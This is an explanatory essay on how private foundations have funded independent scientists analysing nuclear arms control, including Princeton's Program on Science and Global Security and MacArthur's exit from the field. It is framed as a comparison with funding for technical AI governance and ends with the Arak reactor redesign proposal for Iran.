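# Philanthropic funding of scientists in arms control policy, compared with funding of technical AI governance

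## The scientists, the organisations and the foundations

Since the early 1970s, private foundations in the United States have paid physicists and other scientists to analyse nuclear weapons policy from outside the government. Three organisations did much of this work: the Federation of American Scientists, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a small group at Princeton University, now the Program on Science and Global Security. Their analysts are independent technical experts, meaning scientists or engineers who analyse public policy without working for the government programme or company they study. They have estimated how many people a nuclear attack would kill and worked out weapons limits that one country could verify another was keeping.

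Much of the work concerns fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Mined uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the used fuel. A country with neither material cannot build a bomb, which is why arms controllers care so much about the plants that make them. Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, for example by using seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests.

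Technical AI governance, a much younger field, provides technical analysis and tools that help governments and others make, monitor and enforce rules on AI. Much of it concerns compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation done on them. The comparison with nuclear arms control starts from the chips, which, like fissile material, are physical goods that few producers can make, so inspectors might be able to track them. The people who know the technology best tend to work for the companies that rules would bind, much as bomb designers work for the weapons programme. Philanthropists pay for outside analysis in both fields, and some of the same organisations work in both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows who will work on topics including how the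 government evaluates advanced AI models, and the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security lists "Cyber & AI" among its areas of work.

### A disputed death toll

Nuclear policy depends on quantities that few people outside government can calculate, and the officials who supply them often want a particular decision. In March 1974 James Schlesinger, the US Secretary of Defense, was promoting the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. He told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union might attack only US nuclear forces, in a "limited" strike, and that the United States had no comparable missile to threaten the Soviets with. When a senator asked how many Americans such a strike would kill, Schlesinger answered 15,000 to 25,000.

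Some senators found this hard to believe. In September Schlesinger returned with computer calculations and estimated that about 800,000 civilians would die if a single one-megaton warhead struck each of 1,054 missile silos and people used extensive civil defences (Drell and von Hippel, 1976, *Limited Nuclear War*). He concluded that nobody could dismiss a limited attack on the ground that it would kill civilians on a massive scale. The committee then turned to the Office of Technology Assessment, a new body that advised Congress. The Office assembled a panel of experts that included the physicists Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin.

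The panel found that the Pentagon's analysts had assumed the warheads would explode too high for the fireballs to touch the ground. An explosion at that height produces little local fallout, and fallout was the main danger to people living far from the silos. It would also leave the silos and their missiles unharmed, so the analysts had estimated the deaths from an attack that would fail. They had also assumed that everyone downwind would find the best available shelter and stay there for one to four weeks. When the analysts redid the calculations with more realistic assumptions, they estimated up to 18 million deaths, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021), a long interview with the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel about his career.

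Eighteen million is the top of the range, and the worst case assumed two three-megaton warheads on every silo. The Air Force later paid the RAND Corporation, its think tank, to show that the Soviets could design an attack that killed only 1 to 3 million, which is still around a hundred times Schlesinger's first answer. Von Hippel suspects that the analysts wanted a low figure, but he calls this a guess. Even without bad faith, an office that wants a missile has little reason to look for flaws in an assumption that helps its argument.

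Credit for the correction belongs to the panel of senior weapons experts and the Pentagon, which did the recalculation, rather than to outsiders. Von Hippel, an unpaid consultant, says he had little effect on the review. At that stage, he and Drell contributed by bringing the findings to more readers. The Senate printed what von Hippel thinks was a few hundred copies of the findings, whereas *Scientific American*, which carried their article, sold about half a million.

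In the 1980s the Princeton group did its own calculations of deaths and injuries from nuclear attacks. Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel wrote in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* that nobody outside government, where most such work was classified, had been able to do this before. They estimated blast deaths by scaling up the record from Hiroshima, and used the government's own manual for fallout. They also counted deaths from fire, which official estimates left out. Ted Postol, a physicist who worked with them, had pointed out that the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of a weapon's explosive power, while the distance at which its heat starts fires on a clear day grows with the square root. A weapon a thousand times as powerful therefore does the same blast damage over a hundred times the area, but starts fires over a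 thousand times the area. The Pentagon objected that fire is uncertain and that its planners had to be sure of destroying their targets. That is a good reason to ignore fire when choosing a warhead, but not when estimating how many people will die.

After the Princeton group published, an analyst at Livermore, a government weapons-design laboratory, telephoned to say that he envied its resources, although Livermore's budget was more than a thousand times Princeton's. He meant that he had not been allowed to calculate American casualties until his superiors wanted the Princeton results checked. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, the group's 1988 article in Scientific American, mentions only one public discussion of the subject by the Defense Department that the group knew of, the one in 1975.

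### Laboratory staff, advisers and outsiders

Weapons-laboratory scientists have the data, security clearances and computers, but they also answer to an employer. Around 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed 400,000 infants in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme and promoted civilian nuclear power, asked John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two biologists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, to review the claim. They put the number at perhaps 4,000. The commission suggested that they fault Sternglass without publishing their own figure, and Gofman went to the newspapers. The episode doesn't reflect well on outside scientists either, since Sternglass had exaggerated a hundredfold if the Livermore estimate was right.

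Von Hippel faced a milder form of the same pressure at Argonne National Laboratory, which the commission funded. In 1971 he and the physicist Joel Primack published an article criticising the commission, and a senior official rang the laboratory's director to complain. Von Hippel's division head asked him whether he planned to write more articles like it. Von Hippel asked whether this wasn't a matter of free speech and heard no more about it, but he began to doubt that he could build a career in policy analysis at such a laboratory. He admits he had used laboratory resources to produce the article.

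Part-time advisers keep their university or company posts and see secret material for a few weeks or months a year. They are harder to pressure because the government does not pay their main salary. But von Hippel and Kurokawa point out that officials can ignore a secret report that conflicts with their politics, because outside critics can neither cite nor challenge it. When Primack asked Drell, who advised President Nixon, why the policy was so bad if the advice was good, Drell replied that he could not say what the advice was. Primack and von Hippel also found cases in which governments used advisory committees to lend authority to political decisions. In 1967 President Johnson's science advisers told him that missile defence would not work, but he ordered the system anyway.

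The best-known group of such advisers is JASON, founded in 1959 or 1960 (accounts differ). Its members, at first mostly physicists, meet each summer in California and write studies for the Defense Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (the agency that makes US nuclear weapons) and others. In 2019 it had about 40 members, who wrote 12 to 15 reports a year at a cost of roughly $7 million, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. JASON chooses its own members, which protects it from political appointees, but the government can still stop paying. The Pentagon tried to end its contract in 2019, the nuclear agency provided temporary funding, and Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*.

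Secret advice sometimes works. In 1967, when a senior officer was talking about using the occasional nuclear weapon in Vietnam, JASON members wrote a secret report opposing the idea. A long-serving defence official said that, to his knowledge, such talk then stopped. Most JASON reports remain closed to the public, but outsiders use the summaries that are released. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Frank von Hippel* (2023), von Hippel describes relying on a 2006 JASON estimate that plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, last at least a century. Whether the United States needs new pits is still disputed. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) attack the nuclear agency's plan to speed up production.

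Outsiders who publish give up insider access but are free to choose their questions and publish the answers. Officials may have to read their analysis too, because journalists and members of Congress will ask about it. A few people have both advised the government and publicly criticised its plans. In 1968 Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe, both senior government advisers, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned missile defence with decoys and other countermeasures. Henry Kendall, a physicist who left JASON and helped to found the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that few people could do both for long. In the American Institute of Physics' *Henry Kendall* (1986), an oral history, he says that arms control needs both kinds of people, since outsiders bring public pressure while friendly insiders can keep the technical record accurate where secrets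 are involved. He also thought that a technical mistake harms a critic far more than it harms the government, because opponents search the critic's work for errors and keep bringing up any they find.

### Three organisations

The Federation of American Scientists began in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Its founders were mostly younger scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They had come to Washington to oppose a bill that they feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. J. Robert Oppenheimer and other senior physicists supported the bill, but Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. The federation had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. Public interest then faded, and after Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union,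 the FBI closely watched scientists who favoured arms control. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts that the federation shrank until the mathematician Jeremy Stone revived it in 1970. It is not backed by a university. Von Hippel, who became its chairman in 1979, regards its small nuclear team as the most authoritative public source on which countries have which weapons.

The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of a protest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 4 March 1969, during the Vietnam War. Its founders, who included Kendall and the physicist Kurt Gottfried, wanted to redirect research from weapons to environmental and social problems. Several hundred people signed up, but most soon left. By early 1972 the organisation depended on Kendall, whose family had a foundation, and Daniel Ford, a young economist. Their campaign on nuclear reactor safety made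 it well known, and in 1981 Kendall returned it to serious work on nuclear arms.

By 1986 the union had about 100,000 members, a permanent staff of 35 to 50, and offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Washington. Despite its name, only 15 to 20 per cent of its supporters were scientists. Members were in effect donors, and the board set policy without a members' vote. Physics Today's *In profile* (2009) gives 80,000 members and a staff of 130. By then the union also campaigned on global warming, and von Hippel guessed in 2023 that climate change took up 80 to 90 per cent of its attention.

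Princeton's program has no members. It dates its start to 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from its civilian programme. Harold Feiveson, a Princeton researcher who had worked on the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, was already worried about countries using civilian programmes to make bombs when von Hippel arrived, and the two began to work together. They were first based in an environmental studies centre in the engineering school. Around 2000 the university moved the group to what is now its School of Public and International Affairs. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* lists Feiveson and von Hippel as co-directors until 2006 and Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser as the current leaders.

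Princeton's group has stayed small. Harvard and Stanford could take in some 20 postdoctoral researchers at a time, while Princeton had one or two, who wrote papers with the senior staff much as apprentices would. Most had been activists before they came. The university gave the group an institutional home and the use of its name, but several of the researchers are on soft money, meaning their salaries last only as long as the grants do.

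### The foundations

The Ford Foundation was the first of the large funders. McGeorge Bundy, its president from 1966 to 1979 and previously President Kennedy's national security adviser, feared that the generation of arms control experts formed by the Second World War would retire without successors. Ford turned to other causes after he left. The MacArthur Foundation of Chicago hired Ruth Adams, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in 1983 to run its new programme on peace and security, and became the Princeton group's main funder for decades. The Carnegie Corporation of New York began to support the group in the late 1980s. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, endowed by an oil executive, and the Ploughshares Fund, which makes grants with money raised from donors, also funded nuclear arms work on a smaller scale.

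The form of a foundation's grants matters as much as their size. Core support, which funds an organisation's general work rather than a single project, allows analysts to change subject as events change. The Princeton group had something close to this. Von Hippel and Kurokawa report that its funders trusted it to set its own priorities, based on an annual progress report and a short proposal every two or three years.

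The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked for many years in Cornell University's peace studies programme, divides the funding of security research at American universities into four eras.

| Era | Who paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to the 1960s | The US government, often in secret | Intelligence money went mostly to Princeton and Yale |
| 1970s and 1980s | Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur | Universities built centres for arms control and security |
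| 1990s | Far fewer foundations | Most large funders lost interest once the Cold War ended |
| After the attacks of September 2001 | The Pentagon, MacArthur and the libertarian Koch foundations | Money returned, partly from critics of US military intervention on both left and right |

These types are rough and overlap, and they fit universities better than the three organisations. The Union of Concerned Scientists had tens of thousands of small donors to fall back on, and MacArthur kept funding the Princeton group long after the Cold War. Evangelista doubts that a fifth era is coming. The second Trump administration has closed the Pentagon's programme for university social science, and he thinks government support for university research on security may end.

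## How the groups were paid, from first grant to a funder's exit

The Princeton group began with a $25,000 grant that paid von Hippel's salary for a year. The Max and Anna Levinson Foundation had given the money to Robert Socolow, the physicist who had set up the university's environmental studies centre, to work on a nuclear issue. The foundation may first have had fusion energy in mind, since Princeton manages the country's largest fusion laboratory. Consumer prices have risen about sixfold since the mid-1970s, so the grant would be worth roughly $150,000 today. The post was temporary. Von Hippel came as a member of the research staff and did not join the faculty until 1984, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Scientist in the Public Square*.

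Sidney Shapiro, the Levinson Foundation's director, visited the group and liked its work. As the group grew, he recruited other small foundations from his network, and together they supported it for its first several years. The group could survive the loss of any one donor, but von Hippel says in the Wilson Center interview that with funders of that size, "we didn't think big".

The group then asked the Ford Foundation for a bigger grant. Bundy was interested in plutonium, and Ford agreed to pay, although the head of its international programme had worried that the group was too ideological. The money funded a critique of the government's plan to develop breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Ford turned to other causes after Bundy left, but its *Core support for the Program on Science and Global Security* records another grant in 2007, of $200,000 for two years.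 By then the group had long relied on MacArthur. Ruth Adams, MacArthur's first security director, already knew von Hippel's work from his many articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### Renewals and soft money

The group kept these funders with very little paperwork, sending them all the same annual progress report. Von Hippel thinks most researchers treat such reports as a distraction and write them so dully that nobody reads them. He used his to explain why the group's goals mattered, where it was making progress, and why the policies it opposed were worse than the ones it proposed. The proposals that followed mostly asked for more money to continue the same work. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, writing the reports not only helped persuade funders but also forced von Hippel to review the group's strategy. When he could not convince himself that the group was making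 progress, he tried another approach.

This is light supervision, and it would suit a complacent group as well as a good one. It depended on programme officers who knew the subject well enough to judge the work themselves. It also left the group vulnerable when those officers left, as Bundy's departure from Ford had already shown.

These budgets could support only a few postdoctoral researchers, who usually stayed for two years. Edwin Lyman, who had just finished a physics doctorate at Cornell, offered to work for nothing and did so for a couple of months before the group decided it had to pay him. He now works for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Zia Mian also came as a postdoc and stayed beyond the two years the group had expected.

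Mian still has what von Hippel calls "soft money" tenure. He belongs to the research faculty rather than the teaching faculty, and his appointment has no end date as long as he or the program can raise his salary. Sébastien Philippe, who von Hippel hopes will lead the generation after Mian's, has the same arrangement. Von Hippel still hopes that Princeton will create another faculty position, but until it does, the program's succession plans depend on further grants.

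The program has never received much government money. It was for a time part of a university consortium that the nuclear weapons agency funded, and it has had at least one small grant from the State Department. Von Hippel did not mind taking such money as long as the group did not come to depend on it, but he believes that Mian disapproved.

### MacArthur's grants to Princeton

MacArthur's grants to the group go back at least to 1987. The foundation lists them under three headings. *Princeton University, Center for Energy and Environmental Studies* covers the 1990s, *Princeton University, School of Public and International Affairs* has most of the later grants, and *Princeton University* has the rest. The table combines the grants for the group's nuclear work. It gives the planned length where MacArthur states one, and otherwise the length in the foundation's list.

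| Year | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $450,000 | 3 years | Analysis for an "alternative nuclear future" |
| 1991 | $500,000 | 3 years | Nuclear policy alternatives |
| 1995 | $320,000 | 2 years | Nuclear policy alternatives |
| 1997 | $320,000 | 2 years | Research on disarmament and nonproliferation |
| 1999 | $400,000 | 2 years | Nuclear policy alternatives |
| 2001 | $600,000 | 3 years | Training researchers in arms control |
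| 2002 | $1,350,000 | 3 years | Research and teaching to improve scientific advice on security |
| 2005 | $50,000 | 10 months | Workshop to plan the International Panel on Fissile Materials |
| 2005 | $2,120,604 | 5 years | The panel |
| 2005 | $2,176,390 | 5 years | Research, training and work with independent analysts worldwide |
| 2011 | $330,000 | 4 years | Weapons risks of small modular reactors |
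| 2011 | $1,200,000 | 3 years | The panel |
| 2012 | $650,000 | 2 years 2 months | The case against separating plutonium from used fuel, and reducing highly enriched uranium in Russia |
| 2013 | $1,800,000 | 4 years | Fellowships, postdocs and part of the senior salaries |
| 2013 | $150,000 | 4 years | The journal *Science & Global Security* |
| 2014 | $1,755,000 | 3 years 1 month | The panel |
| 2017 | $2,050,000 | 6 years 8 months | Training and the journal |
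| 2018 | $2,800,000 | 6 years | Core support |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | 4 years | Core support, as a final grant |

MacArthur puts its support for the program since 2001 at more than $18 million, in a note to Mian and von Hippel's *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (2023). It lists $15.1 million of the program's grants under the School of Public and International Affairs. It lists two others, from 2011 and 2014, under the university as a whole. Those two went to the fissile materials panel, a group of experts from 16 countries that the program hosts. Including them brings the total to $18.0 million, which is the better figure for what the program received.

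Only the last two grants, about a fifth of the $18 million, were labelled core support. The others had stated purposes, but these did not have to be restrictions, so the grants could still fit von Hippel's account of funders who let the group choose its own priorities. Some purposes, such as "nuclear policy alternatives", were wide enough to cover almost anything the group did. Others were narrower, such as small modular reactors and the case against separating plutonium. The Nautilus Institute's *MacArthur awards $13.4 million to study and support enhanced nuclear security* describes the round of awards in which Princeton received $980,000 for those two purposes. But the group wrote its own proposals, and it had been arguing against the use of plutonium as a fuel since the 1970s.

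Through the 1990s, MacArthur's grants to the group were worth between $160,000 and $200,000 a year. In 2003 the foundation began an initiative to create posts for scientists in security policy, and its two large grants of 2005 came to about $860,000 a year over their planned length. The group had started with several small donors but now relied mainly on MacArthur.

### Princeton's income before and after the exit

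MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. Just before that, its 2017 and 2018 grants were together worth about $775,000 a year. Princeton University's *Grant Awarded to Program on Science and Global Security* (2020) describes a two-year, $600,000 grant from Carnegie, which added $300,000 a year. MacArthur was therefore providing 72 per cent of the two foundations' combined total of about $1.07 million a year.

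The true figure was probably higher. MacArthur planned the 2005 grants for five years but lists them as having lasted eight, so its listed lengths may include extensions, which would make the yearly amounts look smaller. The Carnegie Corporation of New York was also paying for a project to interest American physicists in nuclear risks, but *Princeton University*, its list of grants to the university, gives no amount for that project.

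Carnegie has since increased its support. In June 2024 it gave the program $750,000 over two years, or $375,000 a year. Princeton University's *Carnegie Corporation Awards Science and Global Security Program a $750,000 Grant* lists eight of the program's continuing activities, including the journal, the fissile materials panel, an experimental laboratory for disarmament research and a virtual reality laboratory. At the Levinson grant's rate for one person's work, adjusted to today's prices, the $750,000 would fund about five person-years, or two and a half people in each of the two years. In December 2025 Carnegie renewed the grant with $800,000 for another two years.

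Carnegie also gave the program $500,000 over two years in September 2025 for a specific project on whether new sensors, AI and missile defences will make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. With the renewal, Carnegie's two latest grants are worth $650,000 a year, about 60 per cent of what the two foundations gave before the exit, before adjusting for inflation. Only $400,000 of that is core support. MacArthur's last grant adds $250,000 a year if the program spreads it over the four years the foundation lists, but in that case it ends in 2026. Other donors may have made up some of the difference.

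Carnegie has since become a more flexible funder. Its earlier grants to the program were for specified research and training, and its 2024 and 2025 grants are the first it calls core support.

### Members and project grants

The Union of Concerned Scientists has enough small donors to survive losing a foundation's funding, but foundations still pay for parts of its nuclear work. The Ploughshares Fund's *2019 Annual Report* lists two $50,000 grants to the union in fiscal year 2019. One was to win support in Congress for a law against using nuclear weapons first, and the other was for the union's work in Washington to shrink the nuclear arsenal and reduce its role. Each grant would pay for less than a year of an experienced analyst's work.

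An organisation with many small donors has to work on things they care about. Public fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s helped the union's nuclear work, but public concern has since shifted to the climate. If von Hippel is roughly right about how far climate change now dominates the union's work, the members have kept the organisation large but not its nuclear programme. He does not blame the union alone, because he thinks climate change has also drawn away academics and people who want to save the world.

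In 2019 Ploughshares gave $90,000 to the Nuclear Information Project, which produces the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. That is a small sum for estimates that journalists and officials around the world use, though the project had other funders. In the same year Ploughshares gave $200,000 each to two advocacy groups, MoveOn.org Civic Action and Foreign Policy for America, so even a fund devoted to nuclear weapons did not put analysis first.

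The federation has since grown rapidly, but in other fields. Von Hippel attributes the growth to a donor, whom he describes as one of Google's founders, who paid for a programme to place scientists in government. Such a large gift may make an organisation more stable and help with its overheads, but it does not pay for arms control work such as counting warheads. A grant for a single project ends when its funder loses interest, even if the rest of the organisation is doing well.

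### How MacArthur came to leave

An earlier funder, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, dissolved in 2001. Its Secure World programme dealt with nuclear and other security questions. The foundation had supported research for *Israel and the Bomb*, a history of Israel's nuclear programme. The book took eight years to produce. Its acknowledgements, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Foundation Support*, list nine foundations, and work with that many funders can survive the loss of one. Princeton was also well placed in 2001 because MacArthur was about to increase its support, from $200,000 a year under that year's grant to $450,000 a year under the next one, in 2002.

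MacArthur's exit followed from a change in how it gave money. Julia Stasch, who became its president in 2014, cut back a long list of programmes and concentrated on four "Big Bets", each meant to achieve a large change within a limited time and then end. One of them was on nuclear weapons. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the nuclear bet paid out $130.2 million to 94 organisations.

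Consultants hired by MacArthur, ORS Impact, reported in February 2021 that they could not see a clear route to the programme's medium-term and long-term goals in the time available. They also found that the grants had made important achievements possible. That month MacArthur emailed its grantees to say that it would wind the programme down. It could have chosen a more modest nuclear goal, and critics complain that it never explained why it left the field instead. Stasch had gone by then, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, had left in 2020 to run Ploughshares. The people who cared most about the subject had moved on before the decision, as had happened at Ford forty years earlier.

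John Palfrey, Stasch's successor, defends the decision by arguing that a foundation that never ends a programme cannot respond to new problems or support new people. He is right, and MacArthur gave unusually long notice. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, objects to the deadline. He points out that experts and officials have been trying since the 1960s to stop the production of weapons material and get rid of the stocks, and that nobody should expect to finish in five or ten years. But in arguing this, he also concedes that the consultants were right about the goal.

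John Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, answers that the world's arsenals have fallen from more than 70,000 weapons to fewer than 15,000 since the Reagan administration. Governments made those cuts, many of them as the Cold War ended, and it is hard to say how much credit outside groups deserve. Politicians rarely admit that a campaign or a report changed their minds. Funders also face the problem that governments need this work at unpredictable moments, when negotiations suddenly become possible. A group that keeps its expertise ready will look unproductive in most of the years when a consultant might assess it.

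### What the withdrawal cost

MacArthur estimated that it provided about 45 per cent of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, most of them American. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put the foundation's share at 32 per cent, or about $15 million of $47 million a year, using a database kept by an association of peace and security funders. If $15 million were 45 per cent, the total would be about $33 million, so the two estimates probably cover different sets of recipients. Even $47 million is tiny beside the $63.4 billion a year that Toma gives for US government spending.

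MacArthur softened its exit with what it called capstone grants. By its own account, it made 42 of them between 2020 and 2023, worth more than $30 million in total. The last 14 were worth just over $6 million. Nine of those, including one to the Federation of American Scientists, were meant to bring a wider range of people into the field, and only four were meant to keep established groups going. One of the four was Princeton's $1 million grant, and its stated purposes included giving the program time to look for other money.

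Toma expected the field's total funding to change little until the end of 2023, because MacArthur's final "capstone" grants would pay out about $10 million a year and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes its own grants, planned to give about another $10 million a year. After that, the shortfall would be about $5 million a year, since Longview's $10 million would replace only part of MacArthur's $15 million.

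The net figure understates the damage to some groups. MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other large funders, and a new donor with different interests would not necessarily choose them. MacArthur also gave long, flexible grants, which small donors find hard to match. In a June 2022 paper that tried to persuade new donors to enter the field, Toma predicted, and was very confident, that the exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. She also saw an opportunity in it, because some funders keep weak organisations on what she calls "philanthropic life-support", and a shock might lead those organisations to merge or close.

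Tierney's own organisation lost its largest grant, MacArthur's $335,000 a year, which was 28 per cent of its budget of about $1.2 million. He gave the figures in an appeal to supporters, *'A big blow'* (Tierney, 2021), where he had every reason to stress the damage. He later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was very stable and would adjust, but Rachel Bronson, then the head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the withdrawal disruptive.

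Princeton was more exposed than Tierney's centre because much more of its money came from MacArthur. Von Hippel said in March 2023 that the program could not continue at anywhere near its existing size unless it found new sources of funding. He added that it had been smaller before and could become smaller again. He thought it might go forward with several funders at once, much as it had in the 1970s.

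MacArthur still funds other work at Princeton. In 2024 it awarded $750,000 over three years to the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, which studies AI and society, privacy, and digital platforms. The center now has flexible MacArthur support, which Princeton's nuclear program has lost. This was not simply nuclear money moving to AI, because MacArthur had given the center a grant of the same size in 2017.

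### The money in 2026

The Carnegie Corporation of New York now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given about $180 million since 1983, an average of a little over $4 million a year. In January 2026 it announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, and the $800,000 for Princeton was the largest award, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026).

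Carnegie has also tried to bring in other donors. In April 2025 it launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview, PAX sapiens, an anonymous donor and Founders Pledge, an organisation through which entrepreneurs give to charity. Together they promised up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026.

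The consortium's promise works out at $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the $5 million gap that Toma had forecast, but this does not show that the consortium has closed the gap. Toma had already subtracted Longview's giving from her figure, and Carnegie was already funding the field. The new money is whatever the other members add, plus anything Carnegie and Longview give beyond what they would have given anyway.

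The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, from which it chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million in all, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Most of the rejected applications may have been weak, but Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the proposals that members found promising at more than $68 million, so the consortium could pay for only about 8 per cent of that work. Carnegie's $8.2 million includes its share of eight of the chosen projects, about $3 million. Counting that share only once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million for January 2026.

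Some of the 12 projects are close to what the Princeton group has always done. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could tell if a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, a British organisation, received $473,500 to estimate China's stocks of weapons material from public sources. Other grants funded war games, crisis diplomacy and studies of deterrence.

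Each of the 12 awards is for a named project. This suits an established university or think tank that can pay its staff from other sources between grants, but it is a poor way to start a group like Princeton's, which grew because a foundation director liked one researcher's work and found him more money. A project grant also fixes the subject in advance, whereas the Princeton group could change course whenever von Hippel found his own annual report unconvincing.

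Princeton's program has kept going so far. In 2026 it brought 18 young scientists and others from 10 countries to its annual school, and its researchers joined a new expert panel on verifying disarmament, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *News & Announcements*. Continuing will be harder once MacArthur's last grant runs out. The consortium's second call, for grants of between $50,000 and $1 million, closed on 29 May 2026. Unless the consortium's members have promised more, about $4.8 million of the original money was left for that call.

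## Turning physics into policy proposals

Most of the foundations' money went on salaries, because the calculations needed little equipment. Von Hippel describes his calculations as "back-of-the-envelope" work, much simpler than the physics he once taught at Stanford. Deciding what to calculate is harder. Analysts look for a number that a political argument depends on, such as the time a country would need to make a bomb, or the smallest underground test that seismometers can detect. They estimate it from published data and compare the result with the official claim. If the estimate contradicts the claim, they can criticize it, but negotiators also need a proposal for a technical change that reassures one side without taking away what the other most wants to keep.

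The Princeton group's work on Iran went through all of these steps, though its first attempt failed. Between 2003 and 2005, von Hippel, Garwin and a few others met Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, to look for limits that both governments might accept. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, the Americans suggested 100 test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran proposed 3,000. The Bush administration would not accept any centrifuges. By 2015 Iran had installed the equivalent of more than 20,000.

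In 2013 Iran elected Hassan Rouhani president. He made Zarif foreign minister, and serious talks began with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Princeton group now had an unusual advantage because Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat who had joined it in 2010, had worked with Rouhani and Zarif on the earlier negotiations.

### The Arak reactor

Iran was building a research reactor near Arak that would run on natural uranium and use heavy water to slow the neutrons. India had made the first plutonium for its weapons in a reactor of the same type and power. At its full 40 megawatts, the Arak reactor would produce about 8 kg of plutonium a year, which is the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants, assumes a country needs for its first bomb. The six powers negotiating with Iran wanted it to replace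 the reactor with one that used ordinary water. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, refused, but said that Iran could change the reactor's design to make less plutonium.

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium, for each atom of uranium-235, so nearly all the neutrons not needed to sustain the chain reaction go into making plutonium. In fuel enriched to 5 per cent, the ratio is only 19 to 1. A core of this fuel with the same amount of uranium-235 would hold about a seventh as much uranium-238, and plutonium production would fall almost in proportion, from 8 kg a year to a little over 1 kg. Running the reactor at half power would cut that to roughly half a kilogram.

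*A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, published in April 2014 by Ali Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues, set out the proposal in detail. Ahmad was a physicist from Beirut and then a postdoc at Princeton. Iran had not published the full design, so the team used a reconstruction that Norwegian researchers had made from Iranian publications. Ahmad modelled smaller cores running at 10 or 20 megawatts on fuel enriched to 5 or 19.75 per cent, and every version produced less than 1 kg of plutonium a year. Von Hippel later remembered the proposal as using 3 per cent fuel. By the same ratio, 3 per cent fuel would still produce nearly 2 kg a year at full power, so cutting production to 1 kg also requires lowering the power.

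Iran would lose very little by this, because a 10-megawatt core with enriched fuel would waste fewer neutrons in uranium-238 and could supply as many for medical isotopes and research as the original 40-megawatt core. Iran already made a suitable kind of fuel for its older reactor in Tehran. Ahmad and colleagues preferred 5 per cent enrichment because 19.75 per cent fuel would give Iran a reason to resume enriching to nearly 20 per cent, from which it takes much less work to reach weapons grade. About 1,300 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges could supply the fuel, so Iran could not use the reactor to justify a large enrichment programme.

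They also worked out how Iran might cheat. It would have to make about 2,700 natural-uranium fuel rods, replace the reactor's enriched fuel with them, and run the reactor at 40 megawatts for nine months. It would then need months more to separate the plutonium, and it had no plant for doing that. The whole process would take at least a year, and inspectors would soon notice the change of fuel.

The idea had a precedent in Algeria. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a similar reactor there, and feared that it could make 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year. China replied that the reactor would run at only 15 megawatts, on 3 per cent enriched fuel, and American analysts calculated that it would then make slightly less than 1 kg a year. Von Hippel learned of the case from Jim Matos, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory who worked on converting research reactors to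 safer fuel. Princeton adapted the Algerian solution to Iran's reactor and showed by calculation that it would work.
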